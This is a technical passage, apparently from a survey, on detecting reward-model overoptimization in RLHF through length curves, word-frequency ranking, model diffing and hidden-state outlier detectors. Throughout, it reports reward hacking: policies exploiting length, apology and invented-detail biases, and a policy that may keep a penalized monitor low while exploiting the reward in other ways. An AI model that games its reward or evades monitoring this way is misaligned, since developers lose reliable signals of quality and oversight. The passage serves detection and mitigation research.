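Suppose reward rises by b for each extra token, the standard deviation (SD) of length is s, and everything else that affects reward adds independent noise with SD σ. The correlation between length and reward is

ρ = b × s / √(b²s² + σ²).

With b = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and s = 50, the correlation between reward and length is 0.71. If the lengths vary less, so that s = 15, it drops to 0.29, an effect statisticians call range restriction. The reward model hasn't changed, and 100 extra tokens still add 1 to the reward. Multiplying the correlation by the SD of reward and dividing by the SD of length gives the slope of 0.01 in both cases.

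A correlation also does not depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the correlation unchanged but doubles the policy's incentive to write longer answers. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by that constant. The slope divided by β is therefore a better guide to the pressure on length than the correlation.

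Strong optimization doesn't in itself change the correlation. Lamparth and colleagues' proof about audits uses a simple model in which the features of responses follow a normal distribution and reward is a weighted sum of them. The best policy in that model has different averages from the reference policy but exactly the same spreads and correlations. Applied to length, the average moves by

b × s² / β.

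With b = 0.01, s = 50 and β = 0.1, the mean length shifts by 250 tokens, while the correlation stays at 0.71. In practice, correlations change because real lengths aren't normally distributed and real reward models aren't linear. Such a change reflects the shape of the reward curve or of the length distribution, and it needs to be explained separately from the shift in length.

After correction for length, a single reward function can appear neutral, biased against length or biased toward it, depending on which prompts are sampled and whether they are pooled. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) presents a method that estimates how reward varies with length across a whole dataset and corrects for it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the same five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all prompts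 fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four newer models all ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before. On maths problems from GSM8K, all five models ended with positive correlations, and for one model the accuracy of best-of-n answers fell by 3.6 percentage points.

### Bunching, saturation and reversal

Bunching at the token limit is probably a common reason for a falling correlation between reward and length. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), plain PPO and one of two methods that use several reward models both pushed responses toward the maximum length the setup allowed. Singhal and colleagues' Stack answers also bunched at their limit of 256 tokens. Once most outputs have the same length, little variation in length is left to correlate with reward. The limit also cuts answers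 off mid-sentence, and a low score for a truncated answer can look like a penalty for length.

Saturation is a real change in the reward model's behaviour, in which extra tokens stop adding reward even though lengths still vary. Singhal and colleagues' averages for WebGPT hint at it. The starting policy wrote 100 tokens on average and earned −0.45. PPO with a strong KL penalty reached 120 tokens and −0.06, and standard PPO reached 230 tokens and 0.25. The first 20 extra tokens came with a gain of 0.39, and the next 110 with a gain of 0.31. This is weak evidence because the policies differ in more than length, and other figures in the same paper imply gains of 0.20 and 0.62, which would mean a much smaller drop in reward per token. Three averages also can't show where the drop occurs relative to the annotated range.

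In a reversal, extra tokens lower the reward. If the reward peaks at some length, training moves the policy toward that peak, and the correlation between reward and length can disappear even though the reward model still depends strongly on length. Suppose that reward depends on length L through −((L − 400)/100)². At 250 tokens, each extra token adds about 0.03 to the reward. Once the policy's outputs are spread evenly around 400 tokens, longer answers score no better on average than shorter ones, so the correlation is zero.

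| Cause | Spread of lengths | Correlation | Local slope of proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching at the token limit | Collapses | Falls | Unchanged below the limit |
| Saturation | May stay wide | Falls toward zero | Falls toward zero |
| Reversal | May stay wide | Turns negative | Turns negative |
| Policy settled at a peak | Often narrow | Near zero | Positive below the peak, negative above |

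### Human preference and length

Singhal and colleagues tested whether longer answers are better. They took eight samples from the starting policy, kept the longest, and had a panel of language model judges, standing in for human annotators, compare it with an ordinary sample. On WebGPT, choosing the longest raised the average length from 100 to 141 tokens, but the longest samples won only 48% of comparisons. They won 57% on Stack and 52% on RLCD, and only the Stack result was statistically significant.

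The reward model and the judges differ most on WebGPT. The longest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.4 SD above the mean. Given the correlation of 0.72 between length and reward, the reward model should score the longest answer about one SD above the average for its prompt, yet the judges saw no improvement. These answers came from the starting policy and were shorter on average than the annotated data, so the difference between the reward model and the judges existed before training changed the outputs.

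*PARIKSHA* (2024), a large comparison of human and language model evaluators across languages, measured how preference varied with the length gap between two answers. Both kinds of evaluator slightly favoured the longer answer, humans a little more than models. The preference grew with the gap at first. Language models chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when the gap was 40 to 100 words. Above 100 words, the preference weakened.

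Suppose a reward model learned a linear relationship between length and reward from pairs with a 70-word gap, where the longer answer won 60% of the time. It would predict a 76% win rate at a gap of 200 words, but the actual preference for the longer answer was weaker there than at 70. *PARIKSHA* suggests that very long answers may have contained gibberish, since models wrote less well in some of the languages. If so, evaluators may have objected to the text rather than to its length. All answers were limited to 300 words, so the result doesn't extend to longer ones.

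Preference can itself be a poor gold measure. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the rejected ones but had no matching advantage in safety-critical quality. A gold curve built from such preferences would keep rising with length. Any property that can be checked, such as a correct final answer or the absence of a dangerous recommendation, belongs on the chart too.

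Nobody appears to have published human judgements of a single policy's answers, sorted by length, at successive points in a training run that leaves the annotated range. Those judgements would settle how the link between gold reward and length changes outside the range. The overoptimization experiments track average gold reward against KL divergence, and a curve against length can't be recovered from those averages.

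### Length over training

In Li and colleagues' runs, length under standard GRPO rose throughout training. Under their own method, which rescales rewards to discourage padding, length rose and then fell. Their 8-billion-parameter model ended at an average of 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, almost exactly where it had started, while its score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The late fall in length came from the changed training objective, so it wasn't evidence that the reward model had begun to penalise long answers.

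Length also grows when a checklist supplies the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Across 500 prompts and eight checkpoints, success on checklist items that require a response to include something correlated strongly with length, but success on items that require it to avoid something had essentially no relationship with length.

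A correlation across pooled checkpoints is hard to interpret, because anything that improves during training will correlate with anything that grows during training. Items about avoidance don't show the correlation, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't only a shared trend. Comparing responses from the same checkpoint would be a cleaner test.

### Plotting the curve and its slope

A developer can avoid most of these problems by estimating the curve itself. The inputs are several responses per prompt from each checkpoint, sampled with a high token limit, and the annotated responses. One fixed reward model scores them all. A suitable model for the score of response j to prompt i is

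reward_ij = a_i + f(length_ij) + error_ij,

where a_i is a constant for each prompt and f is a flexible curve, such as a spline (short polynomial pieces joined smoothly). The constants remove differences between prompts, and f then describes how reward changes with length among answers to the same prompt.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* uses another flexible method, locally weighted regression. To estimate the curve at 300 tokens, for example, the method takes a fixed fraction of the responses, those with lengths closest to 300, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line to them. Repeating this at every length traces out the curve, and each line's slope estimates the curve's slope at that length. In practice, the paper uses a robust version that limits the influence of outliers. The published method pools all prompts, so the developer would first need to remove the prompt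 constants.

The fit should include every sampled response. Keeping only the highest-scoring response from each set would artificially flatten the curve, because a short response would be kept only if something other than its length gave it an unusually high score.

The next step is to mark the annotated range on the plot, with vertical lines at the median and the 1st and 99th percentiles for the relevant type of prompt. The local slope at length L is then approximately

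[f(L + 25) − f(L − 25)] / 50.

The slope of the reward-length curve is most useful at three lengths: the median of the annotated data, its 99th percentile and the policy's current median. Resampling the prompts and refitting the curve a few hundred times shows how uncertain each slope is. If the policy's median is beyond the 99th percentile and the slope there is still positive, the reward model is giving higher scores to longer outputs at lengths where annotators judged few or no examples.

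A fitted curve of reward against length should stop at the longest observed response, because a flat line beyond that point may reflect only the fitting method. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with reward models that score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, warns that a neural network trained to estimate length bias can saturate or become unstable on unusually long steps. It adds a penalty proportional to length as a safeguard.

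Even a good curve does not separate the effect of length from the effects of other features, since longer answers may also contain more facts or headings. A padding test like Fein and colleagues' helps separate them. The developer lengthens a few hundred answers without adding content and measures the change in reward. If the curve rises but padding does not increase reward, the reward model is probably responding to content or style that tends to come with length.

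Finally, the developer repeats the exercise with a gold measure. For each band of lengths, judges compare pairs of answers to the same prompt that differ in length by, say, 100 tokens. If the proxy reward rises by 1 over those 100 tokens, the reward model predicts that the longer answer will win 73% of the time. A win rate near 50% would show that the extra reward for length is unjustified in that band. With 200 pairs per band, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 73% from 50%. The lengths that matter most are those where the proxy curve still rises and the gold curve is flat or falling.

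### A reward model that learns its own length curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, automated the fitting of a nonlinear curve and used it to correct the reward model. They worked with part of Anthropic's dialogue data and two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. Training has three stages:

1. An ordinary reward model trains on the preference data and acquires its usual length bias.
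2. A small network learns to predict the reward from length alone. It converts the token count into 32 numbers, in the way language models encode a word's position, and passes them through a few layers to produce a predicted reward. Training maximises the absolute correlation between this prediction and the actual reward.
3. The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time. The reward model learns to fit the annotators' choices while reducing the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The small network then refits whatever length bias remains.

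The second stage can learn a curved relationship between length and reward even though it uses a correlation. The average reward at each length correlates better with reward than any other function of length, so a successful network learns that average. But stretching or shifting the curve leaves its correlation unchanged, and turning it upside down leaves the absolute correlation unchanged. A developer would therefore have to regress the actual rewards on the network's predictions before reading a slope in reward per token from them.

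In the learned curve, reward rose steeply and almost linearly with length up to 100 tokens. Above that, the curve was much flatter and in some cases sloped slightly downward. Similar flattening supposedly marks overoptimization, but these responses came from the preference data, and no policy had yet trained against the reward model. The annotated range also extends past 100 tokens. In the log-normal fit to Park and colleagues' figures for the same source of dialogue data, about a quarter of preferred responses are longer than that. The bend is therefore a property of the reward model inside its range, and the curve's shape on the much longer outputs of a trained policy remains unknown.

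The correction made the Qwen reward model's accuracy depend less on whether annotators preferred the longer or the shorter response. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they preferred the longer response and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 69.8% against 70.1%. Best-of-8 answers shortened from 148 tokens to 125 on average, and answers after DPO on labels from the corrected model shortened from 254 to 174.

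It is less certain that the nonlinear curve was responsible. ODIN, an earlier method that assumes a linear relationship, produced even shorter best-of-8 answers, at 115 tokens. With GPT-4 as the judge, its length-adjusted win rate against the starting model was 71.4%, compared with 72.6% for the new method. The gap was wider after DPO (58.9% compared with 62.2%), but the two methods differ in more than the shape of the curve.

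Subtracting the whole curve can also remove reward that longer answers deserve. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour more detailed responses for good reasons. The average reward at each length reflects both those reasons and the bias, and separating them requires a gold measure.

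## Finding style changes that nobody listed in advance

Developers measure length, headings and copying because earlier policies exaggerated them. A policy can also develop a habit that nobody thought to measure, such as overusing a particular metaphor, while every measured feature stays normal. Finding such a habit takes either a person who notices it or a method that compares outputs without a preset list of features.

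### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit in detail. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when an even bigger rise led OpenAI to investigate again.

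Comparing word rates between releases showed that the habit was growing, but not where it came from. OpenAI then split responses by the personality the user had selected. "Nerdy", an optional personality with a system prompt asking for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

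Splitting the data also prevents a misreading of the overall rate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. If Nerdy's users had started getting the same kind of responses as everyone else, goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Holding the task fixed matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins and may also tend to earn unusual rewards. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so this figure shows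 the direction of the bias but not its strength. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the playful tone around them, which the reward was meant to favour. Scoring the same output with "goblin" and with a plainer word would separate the two.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the reward alone didn't explain creature words elsewhere. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general style. A chart of raw rates could easily hide such a pattern. On that chart, a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% looks flat beside a rise from 1% to 3%, but the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic scale.

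OpenAI doesn't describe the data behind the Nerdy reward or say how often it contained creature words or whether it included human comparisons. The account documents style drift and a way to diagnose it, but it can't show whether the outputs went outside the range of styles in any annotated data.

A general-purpose reward model can have a similar quirk. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this persistently until training collapsed. They present it as a single case and report no rates. (Their remedy gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, internal activations that can also help to measure novelty.)

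### When the baseline drifts

Developers often reuse model outputs as training data, which can make a habit stronger and harder to detect. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded outputs contain a verbal tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and its outputs enter the fine-tuning data of a later model. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause of one such tic, mentioning goblins and gremlins, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet creature words were more common in its responses than in GPT-5.4's.

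A monitor that compares each policy only with the latest data can miss this growth. Suppose a word starts in 0.1% of responses, each round of training doubles its rate, and the developer collects the next round's preference data from the newest policy. In every round, the policy uses the word only twice as often as it appears in the latest data, which may not trigger an alarm. After five rounds, the word is in 3.2% of responses, 32 times the original rate. KL divergence has the same weakness when the developer fine-tunes the next reference policy on these outputs, because the new reference also uses the word more often and the divergence starts again from zero.

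A word can be common in the reward model's current training data but almost absent from the earliest data, so a developer needs both as baselines. Comparing outputs with the current data shows where the reward model must extrapolate now. Comparing them with a frozen copy of the earliest data, preferably written by people, shows how far the style has moved in total.

Even when a habit is common in the preference data, the reward model may get little evidence about it, because it learns only from differences between the two responses in a pair. If a share p of responses contains a word, and the two responses in a pair are independent, then 2p(1 − p) of pairs contain it in exactly one response. That is half of all pairs at p = 0.5 but fewer than 10% at p = 0.95, so annotators can rarely choose between a response with a nearly universal habit and one without it.

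Annotators can also reward a word they don't prefer if it tends to appear in better answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". A reward model trained on preference data from its outputs gave higher scores to responses with the word, and further training raised the share of responses containing it from 19.4% to nearly 100%. Yet GPT-4.1, which supplied the labels, preferred the response without the word 79.4% of the time in pairs with otherwise similar content. When the answers with and without the word were of similar quality, the word didn't become more common.

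A workaround can also keep monitoring from detecting a habit. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Such an instruction lowers the measured rate of the habit but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer should also sample outputs without it.

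### Ranking words against the preference data

OpenAI could count goblins only after someone had noticed them. A script can instead count every word in the policy's outputs and in the annotated responses, then rank the words by how much their rates differ. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* isn't about reward models, but this 2026 paper sets out a standard formula for the ranking, which dates from 2008. If a word occurs y times among n words of policy output and y′ times among n′ words of preference data, its log-odds ratio is

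δ = log[(y + α) / (n + α₀ − y − α)] − log[(y′ + α) / (n′ + α₀ − y′ − α)].

The small constant α keeps the formula finite when a count is zero, and α₀ is α times the number of words in the vocabulary. Dividing δ by its standard deviation, which is roughly √(1/(y + α) + 1/(y′ + α)), gives a z-score. Suppose that each set contains a million words, the vocabulary has 50,000, and α = 0.5:

| Word | Policy outputs | Preference data | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
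|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 5 | 0 | 2.40 | 1.6 |
| Creature word | 40 | 4 | 2.20 | 4.4 |
| Common word | 3,000 | 2,500 | 0.18 | 6.8 |

Ranking by log-odds puts a word with only five occurrences first, while ranking by z-score puts a 20% rise in a common word first. The developer can find tics by discarding words with low z-scores and sorting the rest by log-odds, which puts the creature word at the top. Among 50,000 words, about 67 would exceed a z-score of 3 by chance alone, so the cut-off has to be strict and the developer should confirm any findings on a fresh sample.

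Repetition distorts these counts, since a single story about a goblin can supply all 40 mentions. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) avoids this problem by counting whether a word appears in a short passage, not how often. It compares model text with matched human text, using 100,000 prompts per language, and finds that many of the most overused words are extremely rare in the human text. *Antislop* (2025) also ranks phrases of two and three words, and keeps each model's 120 most overused words and 40 most overused phrases as a "fingerprint". It compares single words in creative writing outputs with a general list of word frequencies, so genre probably explains some of the differences. Annotated responses to the same prompts are a better baseline for drift.

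The number of samples limits what a ranking can find. Suppose a word such as "goblin" occurs in one response in 10,000 and then becomes 175% more common. Detecting the rise with a z-score of 3 takes about 120,000 responses from each release. ChatGPT's traffic easily supplies that many, but a few hundred samples from a training checkpoint would probably not contain the word. In contrast, 256 samples would be more than enough to detect apologies spreading from 2% of responses to 90%.

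The way a developer combines scores across prompt types also affects which habits they find. The 2026 paper with the log-odds formula ranks each word by the lower of its z-scores on two benchmarks, to find words that are distinctive on both. That rule could have missed ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin" while it was concentrated in one personality. Ranking by the highest z-score would find habits confined to one condition, but it would also produce more false alarms.

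The developer should also repeat the ranking for each new model, because fixed lists of tics go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) scores models on 16 classes of familiar AI phrasing. Six of these classes, including three of the best known, had a median score of zero in every domain where the benchmark scored them, so the typical model used them no more than people did.

### Asking a language model to propose differences

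Word counts can't detect style changes that have no fixed wording, such as a more confident tone. A language model can read two sets of outputs and describe how they differ. It may also report differences that aren't there, so each one needs to be tested on new samples.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare the responses of two models. They group prompts by topic and show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from each group, from which it proposes one difference per group. A second language model then scores how well responses to held-out prompts fit each description, without being told which model wrote them. A proposed difference is kept only if these scores separate the two models after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

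In one test, one of two identical models received a hidden instruction to adopt a persona. The test covered 36 personas, with four runs each, and in every run at least one surviving proposal identified the persona. These changes were large, and real ones can be subtler. After ten edits to facts stored in a Llama 3 model, some about places such as Tirana, the method found that unrelated answers had drifted toward the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, even though scores on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions had barely changed.

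The results depend strongly on the prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposals survived on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts about people and other named subjects. The first result suggests that false alarms are rare, but the difference between the two shows that an audit can easily miss a real change because of the prompts it uses. Each proposal costs about $0.09, so running several sets of prompts is cheap.

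*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 real user prompts and tested the proposed differences on 500 others. It found an undocumented increase in tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The paper reports how often a difference appears separately from how reliably it identifies the right model. When one model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, for example, harmful advice appeared on only 3.4% of the test prompts but always came from that model, a difference that a single combined score could have hidden.

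Their approach missed a model's trained assumption that its user was female, which the model almost never expressed on these prompts. Rare words are also easy to miss. If a word occurs in one response in 1,000, 20 responses have only a 2% chance of containing it, so a language model that reads 20 pairs would almost certainly miss it. Word ranking can cover far more text with the same compute.

Both studies compared models with each other, not with preference data. For a range check, the developer can replace one model's outputs with annotated responses from the preference data. As with a classifier, repeating the comparison with the reference policy's outputs shows which differences existed before training.

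### Searching the preference data and the reward model

Similar methods can find features to monitor before policy training begins. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then takes the difference between the two responses in each pair. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a complicated signal into a few recurring parts, to these differences. The network learns 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair, and a language model names each feature. A regression then estimates how each feature affects the annotators' choices, with length held constant.

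This separates the features that vary within pairs from those that annotators favour or reject. Across seven datasets, the features captured an average of 67% of the predictive signal that a full reward model found. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, apparently because it was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could also apply that penalty to prompts where sustainability matters. With only 32 features, the method is unlikely to isolate something as rare as a creature word.

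Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search the reward model itself for biases. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each feature while changing little else. The search keeps features that raise the reward but make responses worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then proposes variations on them and repeats the process.

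Researchers tested 17 candidate biases on new prompts for a leading Skywork reward model, and 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included putting triple spaces between words and ending answers about Python debugging with "Hope this helps!" The search found triple spaces by luck, after one sampled response contained a typo. In a follow-up on questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead implies a 93% win rate, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

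Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model and found that the search works best for features that are neither very rare nor nearly universal in the sampled responses. The search also needs to cover many kinds of prompts, because the Skywork model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of requests. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a smaller sample of 50 response pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model and found six potential biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

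Such a search may find a bias that the policy never learns. For example, if the reference policy almost never writes triple spaces, training has few chances to reward them. The developer can add each feature to the monitor and check whether its rate rises in the policy's samples.

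## Measuring novelty in a model's internal representations

Word counts and written descriptions both produce differences that a person can read. A developer can also compare responses without naming any feature, by using a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Responses that the model processes in similar ways have similar hidden states, so a response whose hidden states are far from those of every annotated response may be new in a way that nobody listed.

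A detector that measures how far a response's hidden states are from those of the preference data can catch unforeseen changes. But it may miss obvious ones, such as a doubling in length, if the hidden states contain little information about length. A large distance also shows only that a response is unusual, not that it is bad.

### From hidden states to a distance

The simplest measure is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the average annotated response, but it ignores how features vary together. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one that follows length and one that follows the count of distinct words, with a correlation of 0.8 because longer responses usually contain more distinct words. A response 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above average on both is ordinary. Another response is 1.5 SD above average in length and 1.5 SD below average in distinct words. Neither value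 is unusual alone, but the combination, a long text that repeats itself, is very rare in these data. Both responses are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For a hidden state x, and reference data with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Its inverse gives a departure more weight in directions where the reference data hardly vary. For two features measured in SDs from their means, z₁ and z₂, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

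d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If the reference data follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, and with two features 99% of responses fall below 9.2.

| Response | Length | Distinct words | Straight-line distance | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and varied | +1.5 SD | +1.5 SD | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Long and repetitive | +1.5 SD | −1.5 SD | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| Less long, still repetitive | +1 SD | −1 SD | 1.4 | 10.0 |

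The last response's straight-line distance from the average is a third shorter than the long, varied one's, but the last response still exceeds the 99% limit.

Real hidden states are much larger. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A developer needs at least 4,097 reference responses to invert it. Compressing the hidden state to 128 numbers cuts the matrix to 8,256 distinct entries.

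Even with 128 numbers, a change in length alone is easy to miss. Suppose the numbers are independent, one of them follows length, and the policy's outputs shift by 3 SD on it, slightly more than the shift from doubling the length of the Reddit summaries. This adds 9 to an average d² of 128, and the 99% limit is about 168. The share of outputs above the limit rises only from 1% to about 4%, whereas a test of length alone with the same false alarm rate would flag two-thirds of the outputs. The average d² is more sensitive than the share above the limit. Over 256 outputs, it would rise from 128 to 137, while chance typically moves it by only about 1.

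### A compressed representation and its outlier index

In 2024, Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, built the compression into the reward model itself. A language model reads the prompt and response, and an added layer converts its hidden state into a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of, say, 128 numbers. The compressed representation is a random draw from these distributions, and a small network computes the reward from it. Training rewards correct predictions of the annotators' choices, as usual, but also penalises each distribution for differing from a standard normal. For one number, the penalty is proportional to

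½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

This is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, in which case the number is just noise and carries no information about the response. Training penalizes any information the number does carry, so it tends to keep only what helps predict the annotators' choices.

Their Cluster Separation Index then compares the trained policy's outputs with the reference policy's:

1. A clustering algorithm groups the trained policy's outputs in the compressed space, and the script finds the centre of each cluster.
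2. The script measures the straight-line distance from each centre to the nearest output of the reference policy.
3. It multiplies each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster and adds up the results.

If 240 outputs form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 16 form another at a distance of 5, the index is 24 + 80 = 104. If all 256 were in the nearby cluster, it would be 25.6. The index is a sum, so the developer has to keep the sample size constant. The published pseudocode appears to pool all the responses the algorithm leaves unclustered, so the centre of outliers in opposite directions could lie near ordinary responses.

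Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only to observe it. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. On 16 sets of prompts, such jumps coincided with the appearance of outliers. GPT-4 labelled most of these outliers as overoptimised, based on severe repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant content, so they were often bad as well as unusual. The evidence for this match is a series of two-dimensional plots, which don't show what share of bad responses the index would miss.

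Outliers in an ordinary reward model's hidden states didn't reliably correspond to overoptimised responses, so a developer who wants this index has to train an InfoRM, even if they use it only as a monitor.

The paper proposes stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. This rule can catch a sudden jump but not steady growth, which keeps the ratio of each change to the earlier average near 1. Length often grows steadily, as it did in the GRPO runs of Li and colleagues.

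It is unclear whether the index responds to length at all. InfoRM's compression is meant to discard information irrelevant to preference, with length as the main example, and policies trained against InfoRM did write shorter answers. If the representation contained no information about length, the index couldn't detect a change in length alone. But the training objective favours keeping anything that predicts the annotators' choices, and length predicts them slightly, so the representation probably retains some information about it. The shorter answers show that the reward depends less on length, but not how much information about length remains in the representation.

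Ordinary reward models can retain information about response length even after developers train them against length bias. Fein and colleagues corrected rewards for length using probes, which are simple models that detect a feature in a network's internal activity. On RewardBench 2, the corrections grew with response length in several reward models trained against length bias, and reached 20% for long responses in one of them, AllenAI-Llama-8B.

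### A significance test in the compressed space

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, replaces the clusters with Mahalanobis distance. It fits a mean and covariance to the reference policy's outputs and flags any later output whose squared distance exceeds the 99% chi-squared limit. The share of flagged outputs is called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. In tests with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, this share stayed low early in training against an ordinary reward model, then rose sharply.

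The paper also compared distance measures for Llama 2 on one set of prompts. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as exploiting the reward model, but Euclidean distance and cosine distance (which depends only on the angle between two hidden states) did not. This is probably because these responses combine features in ways that are rare in the reference data, as in the two-feature example.

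Two preprocessing steps, described in footnotes, make the 1% false alarm rate less certain. The researchers first transform the representations with a mapping that makes exploitative responses stand out more, and filter out extreme samples so that the rest are closer to a normal distribution. Removing outliers from the reference data shrinks the covariance and makes ordinary responses look more distant. With two features, for example, dropping the outermost 10% would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to about 3%. A developer can check the rate by measuring the share of held-out reference responses that the test flags.

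Both papers measure distance from the reference policy's outputs. In the 2025 experiments, the reference policies were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, while the reward models were trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. A large distance therefore meant that training had changed the policy, whether or not its outputs had left the annotated range. To check for that, a developer can fit the mean and covariance to annotated responses instead.

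Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward during training. With Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to plain InfoRM's in 39.2% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and preferred plain InfoRM's in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. But the distance is no longer an independent warning sign once training penalizes it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any metric used as a penalty or stopping signal comes under optimization pressure, and that a policy may learn to keep it low while exploiting the reward in other ways.

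Their survey also describes CausalRM, a reward model that splits its representation into a part meant to reflect real preferences and a part that captures confounders such as verbosity. A developer looking for length drift should monitor the confounder part, since the preference part is supposed to exclude length.

### Energy scores

Some developers have access only to a reward model's scores. For this case, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the energy score, a novelty measure for classifiers. For two responses to a prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), it is

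S = −log[exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

A higher score is supposed to mean less familiar text. The score was tested on summaries using a reward model based on DeBERTa, with the prompts, the responses or both translated from English into French, Spanish and German. AUROC in the table is the probability that the score ranks a random translated example as less familiar than a random original, so guessing gives 50%.

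| Translated text | Reward model's accuracy | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 63% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 73% |
| Both | 64.4% | 77% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. The sensitivity to responses matters for policy training because the responses can change while the prompts stay the same. Low sensitivity to prompts is also a problem for range checks, because a reward model that makes little use of the prompt may represent an overlong summary much like an ordinary how-to answer.

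LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the responses. When they changed only a few words, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence. When they changed many, confidence fell as well. If length drift has a similar effect, the reward model would be most overconfident just outside the annotated range.

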